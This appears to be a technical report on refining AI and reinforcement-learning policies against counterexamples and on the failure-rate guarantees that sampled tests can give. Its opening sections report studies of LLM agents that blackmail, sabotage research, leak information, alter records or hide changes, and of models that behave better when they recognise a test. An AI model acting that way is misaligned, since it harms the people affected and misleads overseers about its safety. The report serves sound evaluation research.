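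Removing bad examples from the training data doesn't close the gap either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on artificial records of tool use raised its leak rate from 4.6% to about 24% in a test where it could leak information. The rate was still about 24% when the harmful actions were first filtered out of the records. Even records that were harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%. None of the models misbehaved in tests for scheming or feigned obedience, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen no problem.

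Tests of agents also need a grader, usually another language model, and training can teach a policy to score well with one particular grader. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using one model to judge agents during training and another to judge them on 72 unseen tasks.

### Scenarios like the test, or broader material

The obvious way to fix a failure exposed by a test is to train the model on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues tried this first and compared it with training on quite different material. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

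| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. The model never uses tools or has to decide whether it will misbehave. Yet training on this data worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests.

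The difference was clearer on a broader automated assessment, which covered behaviour unlike the three tests. Training on the similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour there, while training on advice worked best. Kutasov and colleagues point out that a developer who trains on scenarios like the test loses the test as a warning sign and gains little safety elsewhere. They saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

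The comparison doesn't show that breadth alone made the difference, because the two sets of data differed in the quality of their replies as well as in subject. Claude rewrote the advice replies in a final step to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, but the replies in the similar scenarios were not rewritten. Without Claude's rewriting, the advice data only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 19%. With both kinds of data, examples of good behaviour helped much less on their own than when they included reasons.

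Training on material even less like the tests also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, then on ordinary conversations. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

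A later post by Anthropic describes new failures that a broad search found in simulated deployments after the progress on blackmail. Agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human go-between. These failures show that the blackmail test covers only a small part of an agent's possible misconduct. The search deliberately explored other situations, so its results don't show that the earlier fixes failed.

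### Models that recognise a test

All these results come from tests, and a language model may detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better during tests it detects, training can improve the test results without making the model any safer in use.

Let $q$ be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests. Let $r$ be its failure rate on those cases and $u$ its failure rate on the others. The measured rate is

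$$F = q\,r + (1-q)\,u$$

Suppose a model recognises a fifth of test cases as tests, and fails in 2% of those and 20% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 16.4%. Training then teaches it to recognise 90% of the test cases but changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to 3.8%, and the developer concludes that the fix removed more than three quarters of the failures. In real use, where the model correctly doesn't think it is being tested, it still fails 20% of the time.

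*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) studies training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, which hide what they are doing from the people they work for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) discusses counterfactual tests in which reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent. Some of the measured improvement after anti-scheming training may therefore come from models recognising the tests.

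Models can also come to recognise tests more often without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case in which, after reinforcement learning aimed only at better capabilities, models mentioned much more often that they were being tested. In one family of open models, extending the last stage of reinforcement learning roughly doubled such remarks. So $q$ in the formula can change between the tests before and after a fix, which makes the two rates hard to compare.

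Models may recognise tests without mentioning it, so looking for these remarks is not enough. According to the same paper, fine-tuning models on documents that describe how evaluations work made them score as safer, although they expressed no awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking a model whether a conversation was a test doesn't reveal whether it had noticed while answering. It also cites experiments that artificially changed models' awareness of tests. The effect on safety varied in size and direction, so $r$ isn't always lower than $u$.

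In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made models more aware of being tested. However, they rated awareness by what the model wrote, from 1 for no sign of awareness to 10 for stating that it was being tested and giving reasons. A method that taught models to recognise tests without mentioning them would therefore have passed this check.

Even so, recognition is a poor explanation for some of the results. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents developed on one benchmark did not improve others, although those look just as much like tests. If these models had simply learned to behave well whenever they noticed a test, they should have improved on all of them. This makes it more likely that the broader gains, in models of the same size, came from a real change in behaviour. (A model could still learn to recognise one benchmark's format and no other.)

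The results from the advice data are also hard to explain this way. Training on thousands of staged temptations could teach a model what a staged temptation looks like, but conversations about users' dilemmas give it much less chance to learn that. Kutasov and colleagues also used models whose original training ended before the blackmail tests became public, so they can't have read about them. The models could still have guessed that the tests were staged.

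When models behave better because they recognise a test, the results make a fix look more effective than it is. The failures with tools are then more trustworthy than the near-zero failure rates after a fix, because the model misbehaved despite any suspicion that it was being tested. The evidence of real transfer is probably most reliable for small models, which seem less likely to detect a test. A low failure rate after a fix is weaker evidence for the most capable models, which can tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance when asked.

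## What does it show when the search finds no more counterexamples?

Refinement usually stops when a search finds no more failures. If a verifier did the search, finding none proves that the policy is safe for the states the verifier covers. With any other search, it shows only that one method found no failures within its budget and range of settings. That result is more reassuring the more likely the search was to find a failure if there was one.

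### The odds of finding a rare failure

For random testing, the odds are easy to calculate. Suppose failures fill a fraction $p$ of the tested parameter space, and each of $n$ tests picks a point uniformly and independently. The chance of finding at least one failure is

$$P(\text{find}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of the space that fails | Chance that 200 tests find a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
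|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |
| One millionth | 0.02% | about 3 million |

If failures fill a small fraction $p$ of the space, it takes about $3/p$ random tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they fill one millionth of the space, 200 random tests will almost certainly find nothing, just as they would on a safe policy.

Such rare failures can still matter. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for whom a single crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To have a 95% chance of seeing a crash at that rate, the carmaker would have to drive about 300 million test miles. (Their appendix says that $2/p$ tests still miss every failure more than half the time, but their own formula gives about 14%.)

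Refinement makes an empty search more likely than these figures suggest, because the developer searches again after every change and stops at the first search that finds no failures. If a policy fails in 1% of the space and the refinements achieve nothing, each new batch of 200 random tests still has a 13% chance of finding no failures. There is then a 94% chance that the loop stops within 20 rounds, and the developer would conclude that the last refinement had worked.

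A larger number of runs without failures can also leave doubt about whether a controller is safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, the controller of a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but a verifier could not certify it.

### The assumptions behind Bayesian optimisation

A guided search can find rare failures with far fewer tests, because it uses the results so far to choose the next test. It needs some assumption about how the results at tested points relate to those at untested ones. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta assume that the robustness value is a smooth, continuous function. Their statistical model gives the values at two parameter settings $x$ and $x'$ the correlation

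$$\kappa(x,x') = e^{-|x-x'|^2}$$

so settings close together should have nearly the same robustness value.

Suppose a search over one parameter between 0 and 1 has measured a robustness of 0.5 at both 0.4 and 0.6. With a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of one, the model predicts 0.505 halfway between those points, with a standard deviation of 0.014. A violation there would be about 36 standard deviations below the prediction, so the search runs its remaining tests elsewhere. If the true value drops to −1 in a strip one thousandth wide around 0.5, the search will probably never find it, while 3,000 random tests would have a 95% chance. Practical versions often fit the width of the correlation to the data, but this doesn't help find the strip if no test has come near it.

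A robustness value can change abruptly depending on whether a walking robot's foot clears a step or catches on it. A policy that can only push left or right may also switch direction after a tiny change in the state, so two runs from nearly identical states may end very differently.

The search also needs bounds on each parameter. For the cart-pole task, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta let the pole's length vary from 0.4 to 0.6, its mass from 0.05 to 0.15 and the force on the cart from 8 to 12. The search therefore can't find counterexamples outside these ranges, such as one with a pole of length 0.7.

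The third limit is the budget of 200 tests. The cart-pole search varies four starting values and three physical ones. Trying just a low, a middle and a high value of each would take 3⁷ = 2,187 tests. Bayesian optimisation can work with fewer tests if the function is smooth, so a small budget makes the smoothness assumption more important. The 200-test check after refinement relied on all of this, and Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta don't claim a formal guarantee.

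### Learning from weaker agents

Bayesian optimisation works best with a score that shows how close each run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues wanted to find failures when each test returned only pass or fail and the agent passed almost all of them. They used two simulated agents, a racing car that must not hit a wall and a humanoid that must stay standing. The final humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to learn a pattern from its failures.

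Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from each starting condition. They used records from the agents' training because earlier versions of the agents had failed much more often. The network's inputs also included how far training had progressed and, where relevant, how much random noise the agent had added to its actions. To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new draws until the agent failed.

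The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, across five agents per task.

| Task | Random starts | Starts that failed in training | Starts with highest predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | found none | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

Random testing needs about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one humanoid failure, which is more than it took to train the agent. The random search took 77 hours of computing time on average, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

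The predictor can work even if it is badly wrong about how often the final agent fails, because the search uses only its ranking of the starting conditions. If an awkward pose is riskier than an upright one for every version of the agent, the weak versions' failures show the right order. Uesato and colleagues' main assumption is therefore that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures.

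That assumption is less safe after refinement. A developer changes the policy where the old one failed, so a predictor trained on the old failures may point to cases that now work. Uesato and colleagues did not test refined policies, but they saw a similar problem when they replayed the starts that had caused failures in training. One humanoid agent no longer failed from any of these starts, although it still failed from others.

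They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed. But in a longer test of 160,000 episodes per version, all but two of the 50 failed at least once, including at least 34 of the 36 that had passed random testing. Selecting with the guided method gave a version more than three times as reliable as selecting with random testing.

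### Later search methods

Researchers have since developed many fuzzing methods for testing agents. These methods generate large numbers of test cases, often by altering earlier ones. Some are designed to find as many failures as possible, and others to find different kinds of failure. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these methods with random testing, giving each 12 hours on three tasks. MDPFuzz, which alters earlier test cases, found the most failures on every task. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, because no time is spent choosing tests.

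The number of failures found is a poor measure of their variety. In the driving simulator CARLA, MDPFuzz found 291 crashes, but they fell into only two groups of similar behaviour. A slower method based on a generative model found 188 crashes in about ten groups.

Guiding the search doesn't always help either. Mazouni (2025), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that MDPFuzz usually did better without the component meant to steer it towards new behaviour. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), three guided methods found 17% to 56% more faults than random testing on a walking robot, but two of them found 23% and 27% fewer on another task. A developer can't assume a more sophisticated search would have found whatever random testing missed.

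### Selection against one search method

Repeated refinement removes only the failures that the search can find. Suppose a policy fails in ten separate regions of the parameter space. In each round, the search has a 90% chance of finding each of eight regions but only a 1% chance of finding each of the other two, which are very narrow. Suppose also that refinement fixes every region the search finds and creates no new failures.

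After three rounds, on average 0.008 of the eight easy regions and 1.94 of the two hard ones remain. A fourth search has a 97% chance of finding nothing, although the policy almost certainly still fails somewhere. The hard regions made up a fifth of the original failure regions and now make up nearly all of those that remain, so the same search is a much worse test of the refined policy than it was of the original.

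If refinement also creates failures, later rounds remove the ones that the search can find, and the others accumulate. One search can then find fewer and fewer counterexamples while the policy gets worse overall.

Kang and colleagues found signs of this on the BipedalWalker task. They refined copies of the same policy, each on the crashes found by one search method, then ran all the methods on each refined policy. The table shows how the number of crashes found in 12 hours changed.

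| Source of the crashes used | Same method | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% |

MDPFuzz and random testing both found more crashes in the policy refined using QDFuzz, which looks for varied failures, than in the original policy. Yet QDFuzz had seemed to produce the best fix when each method checked only the fix made from its own crashes. Different methods had hardly any failing starting points in common, so a developer who used only QDFuzz would have had little chance of noticing the increase.

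Refinement can avoid this. SeqDivFuzz, which stops tests early when they resemble previous ones, found only 85 crashes, but refining on them was the only fix that reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods, by between 2% and 79.5%. This suggests that variety in the counterexamples matters more than their number, though one task is weak evidence.

The exact percentages may also be unreliable. Elsewhere in the same paper, QDFuzz finds 7,330 crashes in 12 hours on this task, compared with 2,418 in the refinement experiment. The count before refinement differs threefold between the two experiments, so a rise of 15% could be an artefact of the set-up.

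### When a safety critic stands in for the simulator

Boetius and Leue proposed their safety critic, which predicts a run's robustness value from its start, partly to reduce the amount of simulation. The critic also avoids the need to calculate gradients through the whole run. Those gradients can become enormous because a run applies the policy repeatedly.

Let $V(s)$ be the true value and $\tilde V(s)$ the critic's prediction. The first step repairs the critic by minimising its usual training loss $J$, while making it recognise every counterexample that still fails:

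$$\min_{\tilde V}\ J(\tilde V)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde V(s)<0\ \text{ for every listed } s \text{ with } V(s)<0$$

The second step changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the expected return $G$, while the critic must rate every listed start as safe:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[G]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde V(s)\ge 0\ \text{ for every listed } s$$

The policy may satisfy the critic and still fail in the simulator. The procedure therefore runs it there from each listed start, and repeats both steps until every run is safe.

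Refinement could also cycle between unsafe policies. In the second round, the critic learns about the failures of the changed policy and may lose what it learned about the original policy's failures. The policy can then meet the critic's safety criterion by reverting to its original parameters. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's constraints.

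The real runs expose failures that the critic misses at listed starts, but they don't cover other starts. Suppose the true value at an unlisted start is −0.3 and the critic predicts +0.2. Neither constraint applies to that start, so neither forces a correction. The policy and the critic may both be wrong there because they learned from the same runs, which had few examples of that situation. If the developer also uses the critic to choose which starts to simulate, the search will skip this one as safe.

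Optimisation can make such errors more common, because the policy can raise its predicted safety by moving towards behaviour whose danger the critic underestimates. The search for new counterexamples should therefore use the simulator, and at least some of its tests should not depend on the critic's predictions. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so it is unknown how often these errors occur or how much simulation the critic would save.

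### A test protocol

Before the final evaluation, the developer should freeze the policy and fix the number of tests. This prevents them from refining the policy until one search happens to find no failures, then taking that as proof of a repair. If the evaluation finds a failure and the developer refines the policy again, the new policy needs a new evaluation.

The next step is to draw fresh starting states, as far as possible with the probabilities they have in actual use. Otherwise, success on the old counterexamples could be mistaken for a general fix. The humanoid, for example, handled all its recorded failures but still fell from other poses. Starting a new search from the old seeds is a weaker check than it seems. Kang and colleagues reused the old seeds in their second searches, so part of the improvement they measured may be specific to those seeds.

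A search may find no more counterexamples because it misses some kinds of failure, so it helps to run a second method that relies on different assumptions. Random testing, or a search that needs only pass or fail results, complements Bayesian optimisation well. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests in parallel, which takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It also helps to try the second method on an older policy with known rare failures. If it can't find those, finding none in the refined policy is very weak evidence that the policy is safe.

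The developer should also rerun states where the old policy was safe, because a falling count of discovered failures can hide new ones. Kang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random settings, and their original walker failed in 16 of them. After they refined it on crashes from random testing, a new random search found 8% fewer crashes, but the walker now failed in 26 of the reserved settings. By their count, 20 of those failures were new, so the refinement had fixed 10 of the 16 old ones. The best refinements reduced the total to 13, but 9 or 11 of those failures were new, so much of the apparent repair here may be a change in which terrains make the robot fall.

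The last step is to widen the ranges of the environment settings, since a policy that is safe within the tested ranges may not be safe outside them. For example, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's penalty-only cart-pole policy did no better than the original policy when they varied settings that had stayed fixed in training. The wider test should supplement the original one, because doubling all seven cart-pole ranges makes the space 128 times larger and spreads the same number of tests much more thinly.

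Wider settings also include more cases that no policy could handle. Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds in the same setting. This excludes impossible tasks, but it also excludes avoidable failures that both policies share, so a developer should check the excluded cases.

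## What failure rate can be guaranteed from sampled tests?

A developer freezes a refined policy, runs it on 3,000 freshly drawn test cases and sees no failures. The policy may still fail in use, but probably not often, because a policy that failed often would almost certainly have failed during the test. The lowest failure rate the developer can claim depends on where the cases came from and whether their results influenced the policy.

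### Fresh tests of a frozen policy

A case here means everything that decides how a run turns out: the starting state, the environment settings and any random disturbances along the way. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy fails on a case drawn from the test distribution. It passes $n$ independent cases with probability

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$$

This is below $\delta$ whenever $p$ exceeds $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. After a test without failures, the developer can therefore claim with confidence $1-\delta$ that

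$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With $n = 3{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.1%. This is the earlier rule that finding a failure takes about $3/p$ random tests, solved for $p$. The bound rises slowly as $\delta$ falls, reaching only 0.46% when $\delta$ is one in a million.

The 95% describes the test procedure, but is easily misread as the probability that a particular policy meets the bound. Suppose developers test 1,000 refined policies, of which 10 never fail and 990 fail slightly more than 0.1% of the time. About 49 of the 990 will pass all 3,000 tests by luck, so most of the policies that pass will have failure rates above the bound. The guarantee still holds, because only about 5% of the policies above the bound pass.

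If the policy fails $k$ of the $n$ tests, the bound is the value of $\varepsilon$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j}=\delta$$

as Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, explain in their account of test-set methods. One failure in 3,000 gives 0.16% and ten give 0.57%. These figures apply to the policy that took the test. If the developer then fixes the ten failures, the result is a different policy, and the test no longer applies to it in the same way.

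### Using the same tests again

Fresh tests can be expensive, so a developer may want to run each new version of the policy on the same 3,000 cases. Suppose the cases stay hidden, the developer learns only whether a version passed all of them, and refinement continues until one does. Every result before the last is then a fail, so the second version is whatever the developer would make after one fail, the third is whatever they would make after two, and so on. The sequence of versions does not depend on which cases are in the test, so it is in effect fixed in advance.

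With at most $K$ versions, we can allow each a chance of $\delta/K$ of passing when its failure rate is above the bound. These chances add up to at most $\delta$, so the version that passes satisfies

$$p \le \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}$$

For $K = 20$ the bound is 0.2%. Twenty attempts only double it, because $K$ appears inside a logarithm.

The bound rises to 0.56% if the developer carries on after a pass, for example to improve the policy's reward. Each step may then depend on all the earlier results, and 20 rounds of pass or fail allow for about a million different policies. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generalise this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If $k$ bits can describe everything the analyst has learned from the data, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most $2^k$. Their SparseValidate method relies on one of the two answers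 being rare. For instance, if the developer stops after the third pass, only 1,350 policies are possible within 20 rounds, and the bound is 0.34%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the developer gets more detailed feedback. If the developer sees the number of failures in each round and stops at the first pass, the same argument gives a worst-case figure of 5.2%.

The argument no longer works when the developer sees the failing cases and trains on them. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of cases, so about 30 of the 3,000 tests fail. The developer patches each of those 30 cases without changing the policy's behaviour anywhere else. The patched policy passes the whole test on the second attempt, and the formula with $K = 2$ gives a bound of 0.12%, but the true failure rate is still 1%. This is almost exactly what happened with the penalty trees on the Follow Car task, where more than 2,000 corrections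 made no difference to held-out states.

Reuse of test data is often less obvious than this. Dwork and colleagues list tuning a training method's settings and checking when to stop as common examples. Their main remedy, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are. Otherwise, the method returns a number with random noise added. Its guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single data point can affect an output. The analyst can make very many comparisons this way as long as they don't overfit too often. However, Thresholdout would not supply a refinement loop with counterexamples, because it never reveals individual failing cases.

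A developer with a simulator can more simply draw a new batch of 3,000 cases in every round. Each version is then independent of the batch that tests it, even if the developer trained on every earlier failure. Bad versions still get several chances to pass by luck, so the bound for up to 20 rounds is again $\ln(20/0.05)/3{,}000$, or 0.2%. This takes at most 60,000 runs, and usually far fewer, since testing can stop at a batch's first failure. A version that fails 1% of the time first fails after about 100 runs on average. If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the developer can allow round $i$ an error probability of $\delta/(i(i+1))$. These probabilities also add up to at most $\delta$, and a policy that passes in round 20 gets a bound of 0.3%.

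### Baheri's theorems

Baheri states five theorems about a loop of this kind, in which Bayesian optimisation finds a failing environment and the policy then learns from it. The learning step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. The theorems don't support a safety claim, because they contain mistakes that are also easy to make in informal reasoning. If they held as stated, developers would not need many of the tests described above.

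The printed update rule minimises expected reward, although safe runs have high rewards, so it would favour unsafe behaviour. It also minimises randomness in the policy, even though the stated aim is to encourage it. Replacing the minimum with a maximum corrects both errors, and the proof of the first theorem uses a maximum.

That theorem claims that refinement converges to a policy that satisfies the specification. The proof asserts that each refined policy has a robustness value at least as high as the one before, and gives no derivation. This is the very thing that needs proving, since a refinement that creates new failures can lower the worst robustness value. Even if we grant the assertion, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a sequence can rise forever and stay negative. The one-parameter model from the start of the report behaves this way when its counterexamples approach 1/2. Its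 worst robustness value is −5/6 after the first round, then −3/4, then −7/10, and it never rises above −1/2. (Baheri's formula avoids this by having the search return the worst case every time, but a real search with a limited budget may not find it.)

The theorem also includes the claim that the reward approaches that of the best safe policy, but without a reason why the reward should rise with the robustness value. The reward did not rise with robustness for the truck that avoided accidents by never reaching its goal.

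The second theorem is a lower bound on robustness. It assumes that robustness changes by at most $L$ times the change in the policy's parameters, and that each refinement moves the parameters by at most $C$. For the policy $\theta_n$ reached after $n-1$ updates, in environment $e$, it concludes that

$$g(\theta_n; e) \ge g(\theta_1; e) - LC(n-1)$$

The guarantee gets weaker with every update. If $LC = 0.1$ and a case starts with a robustness of −0.2, then after ten updates we know only that its robustness is at least −1.2. The proof also assumes that robustness never falls, but if that were true, the starting value would be a tighter lower bound and this one would be pointless.

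Even without that extra assumption, the inequality limits how soon refinement can create new failures. A case that starts with a margin of 0.8 can't become a failure within eight updates. Using this limit requires knowing $L$ for the whole closed loop, though, and small changes in a policy can have very large effects over a long run.

The third theorem comes closest to the question of this section. For a loop of $K$ iterations and $N$ samples, it bounds the difference between the policy's average reward on the data and its true average reward:

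$$\epsilon \le 2K\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal D)+\sqrt{\frac{8K\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal D)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available policies could fit random noise. The theorem assumes independent samples, but the loop's data are counterexamples, selected because the policy failed on them. The theorem also bounds an error in expected reward, and a policy can earn a high average reward but still crash from some starting states.

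The formula also has an arithmetic mistake. The proof adds up $K$ terms of the form $\sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)/N}$. With $K = 10$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each term is 0.103 and the sum is 1.03, but the formula gives 0.49. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an error bound of 1.03 is uninformative. The sum is unnecessary, however, because the final policy's error isn't the total of all the earlier policies' errors. If the samples were independent, the final policy's own term of 0.103 would be enough. A bound of this type covers every available policy at once, so, as Dwork and colleagues point out, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chose among them adaptively. But for large neural networks, such bounds are often too loose to be useful.

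The fourth theorem assumes that the improvement in reward shrinks from round to round and concludes that the loop converges to a safe policy. But reward can also stop improving at an unsafe policy. Under the fifth theorem, if the simulator differs from the real environment by at most $\epsilon$, the expected reward differs by at most $\epsilon$. The theorem never defines the distance between the two environments, so it assumes its own conclusion. Small errors at each step can add up over a run, just as small changes to the policy can. Baheri reports no experiments that could make up for the gaps in the proofs.

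### Counting the cases that shaped the policy

A developer can train on failing cases and still get a sound guarantee, provided that only a few cases determined the final policy. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 independent cases, and a fixed procedure could rebuild the final policy from 50 of them. The policy passes the other 9,950. If the developer had picked those 50 cases beforehand, the other 9,950 would be a fresh test, because the policy would not depend on them.

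The developer chose the 50 after seeing results, so the bound has to allow for every set of 50 they might have chosen. There are about $10^{135}$ such sets, but the logarithm of that number is only about 312. Allowing for every possible size $k$ as well, we get

$$p \le \frac{\ln\binom{N}{k}+\ln(N/\delta)}{N-k}$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.3% for a policy rebuilt from 50 cases and about 0.5% for one rebuilt from 5. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network. This approach is called sample compression, and *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) traces it to Littlestone and Warmuth in the 1980s.

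Counting every possible set is wasteful if the procedure could never have chosen most of them. Much of the work on better bounds comes from the scenario approach, which Campi and Garatti helped develop. An engineer draws random scenarios, turns each into a constraint, finds the best design that satisfies them all, and asks how likely that design is to violate the constraint from a new scenario. The answer depends on the number of support constraints, meaning those whose removal would change the design.

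In the one-parameter model, whose output $\theta - x$ must not be negative, the best $\theta$ is the largest sampled value of $x$, so there is one support constraint however many samples the engineer draws. If 10,000 values are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, the failure rate $1-\theta$ exceeds 0.03% with a probability of 5%. Random samples therefore make the model safe on almost all of the interval, whereas badly chosen counterexamples left it unsafe on half.

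In *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023), Campi and Garatti extended the theory to any procedure with a property they call preference, which means that removing cases the procedure did not keep never changes which ones it keeps. Ordinary neural network training lacks this property because every training example affects the weights.

### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, show how to give any training method this property. Their algorithm looks very much like counterexample-guided refinement. It starts with $N$ independent cases, an initial policy and an empty list. Each round has three steps:

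1. Run the current policy on every case that is not on the list. If it passes them all, stop.
2. Otherwise, add the case with the worst violation to the list.
3. Retrain the policy on the list and go back to the first step.

Preference follows from the second step. The algorithm always picks the worst remaining case, so deleting a case it never picked does not change any of its choices.

The length of the list limits the average failure rate. To see why, suppose one more case is drawn and the algorithm is run on all $N+1$. If the extra case stays off the list, then by preference the algorithm would have produced the same policy without it, and that policy passes it. So if the policy trained on the original $N$ cases fails on the extra one, the extra case must be on the list from the longer run. All $N+1$ cases came from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be on that list.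 The average failure rate is therefore at most the list's expected length divided by $N+1$. If the algorithm picks 50 of 10,001 cases on average, this bound is about 0.5%.

A bound that holds with high confidence needs a margin on top, and *Learning by Compression* (2026) likewise treats the share of cases kept as an estimate of the risk to which a margin must be added. In the version that Paccagnan and colleagues use in 2025, the bound for a list of $k$ cases is the $\varepsilon$ that solves

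$$\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}=\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{m=k}^{N-1}\binom{m}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}$$

The first term of the sum is 1. Keeping only that term gives essentially the older bound, so the improvement comes from the other terms. The table compares the two bounds for 10,000 cases and 95% confidence.

| Cases on the list | Share of all cases | Older compression bound | Bound with preference |
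|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.045% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0.74% |
| 500 | 5% | 21% | 5.7% |

Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that nobody can improve the newer bound using preference alone. They construct a procedure, based on sorting random numbers between 0 and 1, for which the bound is wrong with probability as close to $\delta$ as one likes. A particular policy can still have a much lower failure rate than its bound.

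The bound also depends on how well the fixes generalise. Suppose a policy fails on 300 of the 10,000 cases, as in the worked example at the start of the report. If each fix only affects the case it was made for, the algorithm has to pick all 300, and the bound is 3.6%, slightly worse than the 3.3% that an ordinary test with 300 failures would give for the unrefined policy. If 50 fixes also remove the other 250 failures, the bound drops to 0.74%. The algorithm also has to pick any new failures among the 10,000 cases, unless a later fix removes them. A short list of picked cases is therefore evidence that the fixes generalised without doing much harm.

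The cases on the list count almost as if the policy had failed them. An ordinary test with 50 failures in 10,000 would give a bound of 0.63%, not much below 0.74%. The theorem holds even if the final policy fails cases it trained on, although a developer would want it to pass them.

### What the theorem requires

The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and the initial policy must not depend on them. A policy already trained with reinforcement learning qualifies if its training used separate simulations. Any cases a developer sets aside to prepare the initial policy do not count towards $N$.

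Retraining may use the cases on the list but no information about the others. It can continue from the previous network, since that network was also produced from the list. The rule for ranking violations, including how to break ties, has to be fixed beforehand. Ranking by robustness value is a natural choice. A case must include every random event that affects the run, so that the same policy always gets the same result on it.

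*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) points out that the original bound applies only if the policy passes every case not on the list. The 2025 version allows failures among those cases and adds them to the count. A developer who stops after 40 fixes with 10 failures left gets the same 0.74% bound as one who picks 50 cases and has none left. Anyone who tries several training methods and keeps the best must divide $\delta$ by the number of attempts, which raises the bound only slightly.

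Compared with a test on fresh cases, Pick-to-Learn saves data but takes more computation. In 2023, Paccagnan and colleagues tested it on telling the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 1,000 images for both training and certification. PAC-Bayes, the third method in the table, bounds the average error of a random choice among many trained models. Each row uses the best split of the data for that method, and the bounds hold with 96.5% confidence.

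| Method | Guaranteed error | Actual error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
| Separate test set | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |

The separate test set gave the better guarantee, but Pick-to-Learn produced a slightly better classifier. Pick-to-Learn's bound was about twice the actual error, partly because cases the algorithm picks early on can lengthen its list even if the final classifier would have handled them anyway.

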